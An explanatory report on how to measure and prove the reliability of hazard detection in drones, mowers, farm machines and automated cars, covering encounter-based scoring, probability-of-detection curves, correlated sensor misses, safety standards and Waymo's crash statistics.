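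The factual reports do not give a probable cause or indicate whether either drone's own sensors detected the crane. The planned flight height was about 200 feet (61 m). The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet, below the first drone's last recorded height. The crane's top 67 feet was an open lattice. If the reported angle of 25° was the crane's tilt from vertical, the lattice began at about 136 feet, so the drones probably hit this section, which was mostly gaps. At the MK30's top cruising speed of 73 mph, a drone that detected the crane from 100 m away would have had about three seconds to avoid it.

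Amazon paused its Arizona flights the day after the crash and said they would resume the next day. The company had already completed an internal review, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025).

### Animals in tall grass and on lawns

Fawns and young hares lie still in tall grass when danger approaches, so a mowing machine can't detect them by their movement. The viewing angle greatly affects how much grass blocks the view. In grass 1 m tall, a camera 3 m up on a tractor, aimed at the ground 10 m ahead, looks through 3.5 m of grass, while a drone directly overhead looks through only 1 m.

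Thermal cameras can pick out a warm body through gaps in the leaves. In 2012, the Danish researcher Kim Steen and colleagues tested this with a rabbit and a chicken in grassland. Their software detected the animals with high precision, but its detection rate fell in the densest grass. In 2014, Christiansen and colleagues used thermal images taken from above. Their software distinguished animals from other warm spots with an accuracy, averaged over the two classes, of 84.7% from heights of 3 to 10 m and 75.2% from 10 to 20 m. Combining frames raised the first figure to 93.3% but the second only to 77.7%, so extra frames did little to make up for having fewer pixels on each animal. Both were small controlled tests, so their results can't be used to estimate how many fawns a farmer would save.

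Robotic mowers move so slowly that they need little detection range. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a mower stops within 28 cm. Yet the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models into dead hedgehogs in 2021 and found that none detected an animal without touching it, and none detected dependent young weighing less than 200 g. Some models caused severe damage, while others consistently caused none.

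A second round of tests, published in 2024, covered 19 models. In all but one instance, the mowers again had to touch the hedgehog to detect it. Larger animals were less likely to be injured, and height mattered more than any other measurement. In effect, a bumper can't detect objects below a certain size, and small hedgehogs are below that size. The tests used dead hedgehogs, which can't run away or curl up, so the results can be used to rank mowers but not to estimate the injury rate in gardens. Hedgehogs are active mainly at night, so mowing only by day avoids most encounters without better sensors.

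### When can one test object stand for all others?

Rasmussen's team later designed a standard hedgehog safety test for mowers. A farming study shows a weakness of this approach, which resembles a factory rating. A draft standard for automated farm machines defined a barrel-shaped obstacle that they had to detect reliably. In 2016, Steen and colleagues trained a neural network to find that barrel. Its precision was 99.9% in row crops and 90.8% in grass, but it did not detect people or other conspicuous obstacles, so a machine using it could pass the barrel test and still drive into a farm worker.

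A light curtain that detects its test rod will also detect any thicker object, because the thicker object always blocks at least as much light. The barrel network and the train's clustering program lack this property. A learned detector's success with one object is weak evidence that it will detect a different one, and tests with the cubes showed that even a purely geometric program does not always detect larger objects more easily.

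Factory ratings are still based on probabilities. The laser scanner standard specifies a minimum probability of detection, which IEC (2025) changed for one class of device. But the maker must meet that minimum for the hardest permitted object to detect, at the edge of the zone, with a dirty window. Detection scores such as mAP, by contrast, are averages, so a detector can score well and still miss every black tyre.

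A rated sensor also stops the machine for everything above its minimum size. A factory can keep cartons out of the zone, and a needless stop only reduces production a little. Grass can't be kept out of a field in the same way. A tractor at 10 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², stops within 2.7 m, so a scanner with a range of 6.25 m could cover its whole stopping distance. But standing grass would trigger the scanner constantly, and a fawn lying in the grass is lower than the crop being cut.

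## How is detection performance measured?

Researchers usually compare detectors for cars by their average score across a set of recordings, in which most objects are large, near and common. The table shows two imaginary detectors tested on the same 1,000 objects.

| Objects | Number in the test | Found by detector A | Found by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and people | 950 | 855 | 871 |
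| Debris within 50 m | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Debris beyond 100 m | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both detectors have an overall recall of 90%, but A finds 90% of the distant debris and B only 10%. B misses 16 more pieces of debris than A but finds 16 more vehicles and people, so its recall for that group is less than 2 percentage points higher. On a motorway, where a car needs about 100 m to stop, B would usually find debris too late.

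Mean average precision gives every class equal weight, but small gains in other classes can still hide a large drop in one. On *TruckDrive*, which has nine classes, a drop of 0.32 in the debris score leaves the average unchanged if the other eight classes each gain 0.04.

### Scoring by distance, size and hidden fraction

Testers can avoid this by reporting recall separately for each range of distance, size and fraction hidden. The ranges should follow from the task. For example, the stopping distance at the vehicle's top speed is a useful boundary between distance ranges. Size is best given in centimetres as well as pixels, because sorting by pixels alone groups small nearby objects with large distant ones, as happened on *TruckDrive*.

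But the groups quickly become too small. Four ranges of distance, three of size and three of hidden fraction make 36 groups, so the 50 pieces of debris in the example would leave one or two in each. Even A's result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Groups also treat all their members alike, although missing a parked car in the next lane is usually harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score each missed object by the hardest braking it would have demanded during the miss. For a stationary object at distance *R*, this is the stopping-distance formula solved for the deceleration:

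$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

If a car travelling at 110 km/h doesn't detect a tyre until it is 100 m away, the miss scores 5.1 m/s², assuming the team's reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The score rises to 9.2 m/s² if the car detects the tyre at 60 m, and reaches the maximum of 10 m/s² below 56 m. For false detections, the team adds up the speed the car would have lost. One phantom object about 20 m ahead lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h.

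On two widely used driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues had chosen for a critical error. But the scores can understate how serious an error is. In one recording, a detector missed a real car almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds, yet the score was only 2.4 m/s². The recording vehicle had slowed down anyway, so the gap closed gently. A car relying on that detector would have kept its speed. The team recommends the scores for finding failures worth studying, not as a substitute for tests in which the detector controls the car.

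Weighting by danger can change which system looks best. The score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) depends on how soon a system detects the objects it could collide with. One system had a recall of 0.50 and a safety score of 0.47, while another had a recall of 0.35 and a safety score of 0.58.

### Was the hazard found in time?

A machine usually records many frames of the same hazard. The most useful score therefore counts each approach to a hazard, called an encounter, as one trial, which succeeds if the machine detects the hazard while it still has room to stop. A per-frame score can be very misleading. A detector that finds a tyre in every frame within 60 m and in none beyond that has a recall of 60% over the last 100 m, but at 110 km/h it always detects the tyre too late to stop.

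Low recall per frame can also look worse than it is. A car at 110 km/h has to detect a tyre by 97 m to stop on a dry road. If the tyre becomes detectable at about 128 m, the car gets ten frames before that point at ten frames per second. With a 50% chance in each frame, and independent frames, the chance of at least one detection is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} = 99.9\%$$

Detection failures in real frames are not independent, because many causes of failure persist from one frame to the next. A wet black tyre reflects little laser light in every frame, whereas raindrops block different pulses each time. The table shows three ways a detector could have 50% recall per frame.

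| Where the 50% comes from | At least one detection in ten frames | Three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Every tyre has a 50% chance in each frame | 99.9% | 51% |
| Half the tyres have a 90% chance, half a 10% chance | 83% | 50% |
| Half the tyres appear in every frame, half in none | 50% | 50% |

If the tracker needs three detections in a row, the advantage of independent frames almost disappears. Even a weak correlation between failures matters when failures are rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) makes this point about two detectors working on the same scene, where a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures limits the benefit of the second detector to a factor of about 100. If each detector fails in one frame in 100,000, they fail together in about one in 10 million, instead of the one in 10 billion expected if their failures were independent.

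In *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots*, Jagnandan, Haile and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based method on footage from a four-legged robot walking through forests and streets. In 482 frames, an obstacle was less than a second from collision. The method flagged only 185 of these frames (38%), but it flagged 20 of the 22 obstacles at least once.

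In one sequence, the software missed all 14 dangerous frames. If frames were independent, a recall of 38% would produce this result in about one in 900 such sequences. The misses probably cluster because the software has to follow a point for five frames before it can estimate a time to collision. One bad distance estimate makes it start again, which can cause several misses in a row.

Jagnandan and colleagues argue that the low recall per frame does not critically undermine practical use, because a robot would begin to evade at the first detection. That is reasonable if the first detection comes early enough. But the robot typically walks at about 1 m/s, so it has at most a metre left when a frame starts to count as dangerous. A count of obstacles flagged at least once does not show how much of that metre remained at the first detection. A robot that reacts to a single frame would also react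 to false alarms, which occurred in 190 frames.

Because misses cluster, the longest gap between detections can be more informative than recall. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, while the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example of a limit on gap length. Its tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash.

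That example uses a template from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which builds a safety argument from patterns of errors over a whole drive. In one pattern, the detector misses an object within 20 m in at least 30% of the frames. Engineers work out which patterns would cause a crash in a given situation, then set a limit on how often each may occur. This connects a detector's test results to the risk of a crash, which a single recall figure can't do.

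Testers also have to decide when a detection happened. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that many tests assign each detection to the moment the sensor recorded the data, which leaves computing time out of the result. SAFe's benchmark scores, for example, do not reflect the 7.7 seconds it takes per image. A fair encounter score counts a detection as happening only when it reaches the planner.

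### Probability-of-detection curves

People who inspect aircraft and bridges for cracks have long had to show what size of flaw they can find. They do it with a probability-of-detection curve. Researchers present cracks of known size *a*, record each one as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln a$$

Here *p* is the probability of detection, and the fitting program chooses the two constants that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. The usual summary is the size at which *p* reaches 90%. A lucky set of trials can make that size look too small, so engineers also calculate a lower bound for the curve and find the size at which the bound reaches 90%. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes this second size, the smallest crack that the method finds at least 90% of the time with 95% confidence, as the standard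 measure of inspection performance.

According to *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), experts in aircraft maintenance first decide what crack size is critical. Engineers then set the detection threshold so that the inspection meets the 90% target at that size. The equivalent for a car would be to decide that it must detect, say, a 15 cm object at its stopping distance, and then find out how many false alarms result from meeting that requirement.

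In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a neural network. They used 239 photographs in which inspectors' markings showed the length of the crack. According to the fitted formula, the network finds half of 9 mm cracks and 90% of 117 mm cracks. The curve from an American study of human inspectors reaches 90% at 139 mm, and the curve in an industry guideline reaches it at 372 mm.

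The comparison somewhat overstates the network's performance. Inspectors had already found these cracks, so the sample contains none that people overlook, and the network may have learned that markings on the paint indicate a crack. The team also set the confidence threshold at only 0.01, which gave false detections in 20% of the images. A bridge inspector can quickly dismiss those, but a car can't brake for a false obstacle in every fifth frame. Two curves are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, so *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) adjusts all its methods to a rate of 3% before comparing them.

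The most useful part for road hazards is a second version of the curve that includes image resolution *r*, in pixels per millimetre:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.446 + 0.881 \ln a + 1.058 \ln r$$

The crack length that the network detects with 90% probability falls from 162 mm at 3 pixels per millimetre to 20 mm at 17 pixels per millimetre. The coefficients for length and resolution are nearly equal, so the probability of detection depends mainly on length times resolution, which is the crack's length in pixels. The number of pixels on target therefore predicts this network's performance fairly well, although a crack needs hundreds of them because it is so thin.

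The main variable can be an object's contrast instead of its size. *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* (2024) uses contrast when it fits curves for networks that look for foreign objects in X-ray images. Contrast would also suit a hazard such as a black tyre on dark asphalt.

A road version could count each encounter as a trial and score a hit if the system detects the object while it is still farther away than the stopping distance. Fitting a single curve to all the trials requires fewer trials than analysing separate groups. But the curve assumes that larger objects are always easier to detect, so it would hide a failure like that of the train software, which failed on the largest cubes.

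The curve also averages over every variable it doesn't plot. If a system detects the blackest fifth of tyres of a given size half the time, and the rest every time, the curve shows 90% for that size. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) mentions a 2014 proposal to report the probability for the harder cases instead of the average where safety is at stake.

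### Comparing shapes in *Too Tiny to See*

When Miekkala and colleagues compared sensors on staged debris, they needed a measure that worked for both sparse lidar points and dense camera-based depth. They scanned most of the objects at close range to make accurate models. For each sensor and distance, their software lined up the model with the measured points, removed the ground and kept the points within 1 m of the object. It then passed the points and the model separately through a neural network trained to classify objects by shape. The score is the sum of the differences between the network's internal features for the two, so a lower score means a closer match.

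Changing the measure reverses the ranking. The table compares this shape score with a standard measure, the root-mean-square depth error, for Miekkala and colleagues' summer recordings. Lower values are better in every column. Neither measure has a unit because the software first scales the objects to a common size.

| System | Depth error at 30 m | Depth error at 90 m | Shape score at 30 m | Shape score at 90 m |
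|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne lidar | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.256 | 0.334 |
| Luminar lidar | 0.190 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Gated and high-resolution stereo | 0.364 | 0.521 | 0.152 | 0.191 |
| Single camera | 0.366 | 0.577 | 0.167 | 0.226 |
| High-resolution stereo | 0.406 | 0.546 | 0.187 | 0.233 |
| Ordinary stereo | 0.518 | 0.567 | 0.199 | 0.272 |

Both lidars have a lower depth error at 90 m than at 30 m, which can't reflect how well they capture the object. The calculation uses only pixels where both the sensor and the model have a value, so gaps between lidar points don't increase the error. The shape score gets worse with distance for every system in the table, as expected.

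The result does not depend much on the network used for scoring. The team tried four networks, and the gated system came first in 31 of the 32 combinations of network, season and distance. Several team members had helped develop that system.

The single camera's good result is a reason to be cautious about the measure. The camera's software fills in depth from what it learned on other images, so a plausible guess at a tyre's shape can score well. The alignment step also keeps small errors in position from lowering the score.

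The recordings cover only 19 target objects, including repeats of the same types, at 15 to 100 m. The vehicles were parked, so the test includes no vibration or motion blur. However, the recordings have the exact distances and known objects needed for a probability-of-detection curve, and running a detector on them could supply the hits and misses.

### Which conditions did the test include?

A detector can also score well because the test left out the conditions in which it fails. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) proposes a protocol for checking this, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. Engineers list risky conditions, including ones suggested by a language model, whose suggestions they review. They weight each condition by how severe a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard detection is, and how far good average results might encourage overconfidence.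 Software tags the recordings using simple rules, such as low brightness for night, and selects the recordings with the highest total weight for close study. The report lists the conditions that had too few examples.

Hüger used 1,000 frames of city driving and a small YOLO detector to compare two ways of choosing 200 frames for study. When frames were selected by risk, 98.5% of them contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% when they were selected at random.

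The increase is less impressive than it looks. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames had any risk tag, and an untagged frame could not count as a success, so random selection could be expected to achieve a success rate of at most about 37%. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any tagged frame would expose a failure. Hüger presents the percentages as a measure of how efficiently the method finds failures, not of how reliable the detector is.

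The coverage figures are more informative because they show that only two of the 1,000 frames counted as night and three as glare. No selection method could have tested the detector properly in those conditions, and a single average would not have revealed the gap. The tags for small and hidden pedestrians come from a detector's output, so they can't mark a frame as risky if the detector finds nobody in it.

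Situation coverage starts from a list of possible conditions, whether or not anyone has recorded them. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply it to camera faults in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They list 22 faults in five groups, give each fault two or three states, and remove combinations that make no sense. The group for wear and damage in use, which includes scratches and dirt, has 108 combinations. Each combination is attached as a condition to a requirement, such as correctly locating pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 m away.

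Such a grid shows exactly what a test has omitted, but it quickly becomes very large. The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, so crossing them all would give about 81 million situations, before adding weather or the type of hazard. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave deciding which to test first to future work. Testing every pair of faults at least once would be a practical start, although it could miss failures that occur only when three faults combine. A filled cell shows only that a test took place, so each cell also needs its own detection rate.

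### Recordings, simulations, test tracks and roads

Where a test takes place limits what it can measure.

| Setting | Can measure | Cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded dataset | Detection rates of many systems on identical real data | How a vehicle would behave after a miss |
| Simulation | Whole encounters, including crashes, in any chosen condition | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
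| Test track | A complete vehicle's response to a known object at a known distance | Performance across the variety of real objects and roads |
| Road driving | How often hazards occur, and performance in real traffic | Misses that nobody notices |

Recordings are the cheapest way to compare detectors, and most of the numbers in this field come from them. But the events in a recording stay the same whatever the detector outputs, which is why the car that one detector missed for 16 seconds never caused a crash. In simulation, the detector's output can affect what happens next. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses simulated collisions to check whether a score computed from detections predicts how often a car crashes, which is a good test of any proposed safety score.

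Simulated images can be too clean, so a detector may find a simulated tyre more easily than a real one. The X-ray study suggests treating a simulator as accurate enough if the probability-of-detection curves from simulated and real images are indistinguishable. This check needs many real trials, because with only a few the uncertainty is so wide that almost any simulator would pass. It also has to include the conditions of interest, since a simulator that reproduces dry asphalt in daylight may still get wet asphalt under headlights wrong.

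Track tests are the best evidence that a complete car can brake for a particular object. But each run takes time, and manufacturers can tune their cars to the few standard dummies that testers tend to use.

Tests on public roads involve real hazards, but nobody knows exactly which hazards were present. If a car passes a tyre without detecting or touching it, its records look the same as those from an empty road. Testers can fit a second, better set of sensors as a reference, but the reference lidar may also miss a flat black tyre that the car's lidar misses. People can review the video afterwards, at least for a sample of the driving.

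Track and road results are more useful together. Suppose road data show that a car meets a tyre in its lane once every 10,000 km, and track tests show that it detects 95% of tyres in time. It would then fail to detect a tyre in time once every 200,000 km on average, if the tyres on the track were as hard to see as those on the road.

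## How reliable must detection be, and can that be shown?

Whether missing one tyre every 200,000 km is acceptable depends on how often a miss leads to a crash and how many crashes people will tolerate.

### From a crash target to a miss rate

Suppose *R* is the tolerable number of crashes per kilometre, *H* the number of hazards the car meets per kilometre, and *C* the chance that a miss leads to a crash. The highest tolerable miss rate per encounter is then

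$$M = \frac{R}{H \times C}$$

The crash rate of human drivers is a starting point for *R*. The AAA Foundation estimates that debris causes 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States, where people drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to figures cited by Waymo. That is one crash per 60 million miles (roughly 100 million km), so a developer who wants to do ten times better would aim for one per billion km. If the car meets a tyre in its lane every 10,000 km and one miss in ten leads to a crash, *M* is 1 in 10,000. A detection rate of 95% would result in 500 times that many misses.

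*H* and *C* are guesses here, and the answer changes in proportion to each.

| Tyre in the lane | Misses that lead to a crash | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000 km | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Every 10,000 km | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every 10,000 km | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Every 1,000 km | 50% | 1 in 500,000 |

Crashes caused by false alarms count towards the same target. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the rate of each kind of perception error by the chance that it happens in a dangerous situation, then adds the results. If one needless hard stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash, the car can make at most one such stop every million km to meet the target, even if it never misses a tyre.

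### How many encounters does a test need?

A system with a miss rate of *M* gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss with probability (1 − *M*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *M*, a test without any misses has to be long enough to make this probability 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-M)} \approx \frac{3}{M}$$

| Claim | Encounters needed with no misses | With one miss |
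|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Detects at least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Detects at least 99.99% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

A system that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test. Even a system that misses 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss.

If a car encounters a tyre every 10,000 km, 30,000 encounters take 300 million km of driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates that proving directly that a car's perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers do would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them by hand would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output at the time. The total includes images of apparently harmless scenes, because some fatal crashes with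 driver-assistance systems began in such scenes. Software could label the images far more cheaply, but the developer would then have to show that it doesn't overlook the same tyres as the car.

### Why 1,000 passes of one tyre are not 1,000 trials

Testers can complete many runs quickly on a test track, but repeated runs past the same objects may not reveal a rare kind that the system always misses. At five minutes a run, they could drive past 30 different tyres 1,000 times each in 2,500 hours. Suppose the system detects the tyre on all 30,000 runs, but one tyre in 1,000 on real roads is so dark and wet that the system never detects it. The true miss rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, but there is a 97% chance that the 30 test tyres include none of this kind.

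Repeated passes do reveal the effects of random noise or of the car's pitching. They reveal little about other tyres. If the results for the same tyre have a correlation of *r*, then *m* passes of each of *k* tyres are worth only

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 passes are worth about 60. More passes of the same tyres would hardly raise that number, so testers should vary the tyre, the road surface and the light instead.

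Video frames have the same problem. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains between images taken 10 m apart. That may be reasonable for changing scenery, but it underestimates the correlation between images of a black tyre that stays in view for 100 m.

Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that each requirement should name the conditions in which it holds, and that together the requirements should cover all the conditions the machine is designed for. This requires more testing, because showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 separately in each of ten conditions takes 300,000 encounters in total.

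### The argument from redundancy

Two sensors that each miss 1% of hazards would both miss the same hazard only 0.01% of the time if their misses were independent. A 1% miss rate is also much easier to prove than a 0.01% rate. Each sensor would need about 370 encounters without a miss, compared with 30,000 for the whole system. The figure of 370 uses a slightly stricter confidence level to allow for two separate tests.

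*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses this argument to recommend separate sensing systems that can each support safe driving alone, such as one with only radar and lidar. Fusing data from all the sensors into a single picture provides overlap but not independence, because the software may rely on all of them working.

The weak point is the assumption that the misses are independent. If each sensor misses a share *p* and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

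$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* at 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to about 0.11%. At a correlation of 0.4 it is 0.41%, so the second sensor detects only about 60% of the hazards the first one misses.

Showing that the correlation is low enough also takes a lot of data. According to the formula Gottschalk and colleagues derive, a developer with a joint limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about 27,000 paired observations, almost as many as it would need to test the whole system directly.

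Separate sensors can also fail because of something they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software that delays or freezes data before fusion, and to calibration errors that shift one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally.

### How strongly do misses correlate?

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a widely used set of city driving recordings, and noted which of them found each of 187,544 objects. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

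| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The correlation between the two sensors' errors rises with distance, probably because small or partly hidden objects are hard for both to detect. The second sensor is therefore least independent at long range, where a fast car most needs an independent check. Beyond 50 m, the lidar still found about a quarter of the objects that the camera missed or misplaced, and for traffic cones the camera made up for the lidar's errors more often than the lidar made up for the camera's.

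These miss rates are far too high for a safety system, partly because a detection counted only if its box overlapped the true box enough when seen from above. A camera that detects a car but misjudges its distance can therefore be scored as missing it. The correlations also may not apply to a system that misses one object in 10,000. The few objects it misses may be exceptionally hard for every sensor, or the different sensors' misses may have unrelated causes.

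Networks that use the same kind of data can make errors that are even more strongly correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects, and the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different designs made almost no difference. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation most, but it stayed above 0.5.

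The correlation was close to 1 for the images the networks were most confident about, and about 0.25 for those they were least confident about. Comparing two networks would therefore give little warning of their most confident errors. There were probably few such errors, though, and some may come from wrong labels in the data, which would make both networks seem wrong at once.

### Where does the same miss rate do most harm?

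*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that switches at random between eight states. These are defined by whether the car is at an intersection or driving freely between intersections, whether its speed is above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it is braking for a hazard. The paper estimates how often the car changes state from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads, then assumes a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 chance that the car initially overlooks a hazard.

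The same miss rate caused more serious accidents in fast free driving than at intersections crossed at speed, probably because braking was more frequent in free driving. The recordings contain 2,870 changes from fast free driving to braking on the same stretch, but only two changes from fast driving to braking within an intersection. Below 15 m/s, where the model counts all accidents as minor, misses at intersections did more harm. The team concludes that developers should improve detection in fast free driving first. That order could change on a different road network.

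The ranking is more trustworthy than the accident rates. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in all states, the modelled car had a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours. The model treats any braking of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard. If the car brakes that hard ten times an hour, it detects about 90 hazards late in 9,100 hours. For the 0.1% figure to hold, only about one in 90,000 late detections can end in a serious accident. Popov and colleagues had no data on how often late detections end in serious accidents, so they assumed values.

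### What do the safety standards require?

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip. A camera that works as designed and still misses a black tyre has not malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers this case. Its goal, according to ISO's summary, is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include inadequate performance and gaps in the specification.

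Under ISO 21448, the developer identifies hazards, sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, evaluates that risk before release and watches for new problems once the vehicles are on the road. The annex on verification and validation is only guidance. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to machine learning. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable. UL 4600, a US standard drafted under Philip Koopman's lead, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must address missed and false detections, the quality of training data, and failures that several sensors could share.

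None of these standards sets a universal pass mark, such as detecting a 15 cm object 100 m away in 99.99% of encounters. Popov and colleagues describe ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and related standards as "guardrails" that leave open how to prove a vehicle safe enough. A number that suits a motorway truck would make no sense for a slow delivery robot, but the lack of a common one gives developers a lot of freedom. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that automated cars should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, and that perception should account for between a tenth and half of the tolerable risk. Within those ranges, one developer could allow 50 times as much risk from perception as another.

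A carefully worded requirement can still omit how often the system must succeed and with what statistical confidence. A developer would have to add both to the pedestrian-crossing example from Shahbeigi and colleagues to make it testable.

### Can fleet crash statistics settle it?

Crash statistics don't require guessing *H* and *C*, because they come from whole vehicles responding to hazards on real roads. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where the human rate predicts 58, and about 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where the human rate predicts 93.

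An independent study supports the overall result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Because people fail to report about half of all crashes, the study may understate Waymo's advantage. Its abstract, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle.

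The comparisons have limits. Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They also use only pre-mapped urban roads, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and its main cities have little snow. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

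These objections don't plausibly explain away a reduction of 82%. The statistics are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence about low-visibility hazards. At the average US rate of one debris crash per 60 million miles, human drivers would have had only four or five debris crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where debris plays a part in a larger share of crashes. Even a car several times worse than people at avoiding debris could have an excellent overall record. Waymo's totals stayed good during the spring of 2026, when its cars drove into flood water and into closed freeway lanes.

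Crash statistics also arrive late and mix results from different software versions. Waymo says these statistics are not meant to establish whether its system is "safe enough", which it decides before release through its own safety case. A new company has no such record, so it has to start with other evidence and a small fleet. Popov and colleagues describe work on combining earlier evidence with accident-free driving as a fleet grows, which limits the harm if the original safety claim was wrong.

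Detection records could provide evidence sooner than crashes. If Waymo's cars had encountered a tyre every 10,000 km, they would have passed about 44,000 tyres by June 2026, more than the 30,000 needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Waymo would have to find the tyres its cars had missed, and count only encounters that tested the current software.
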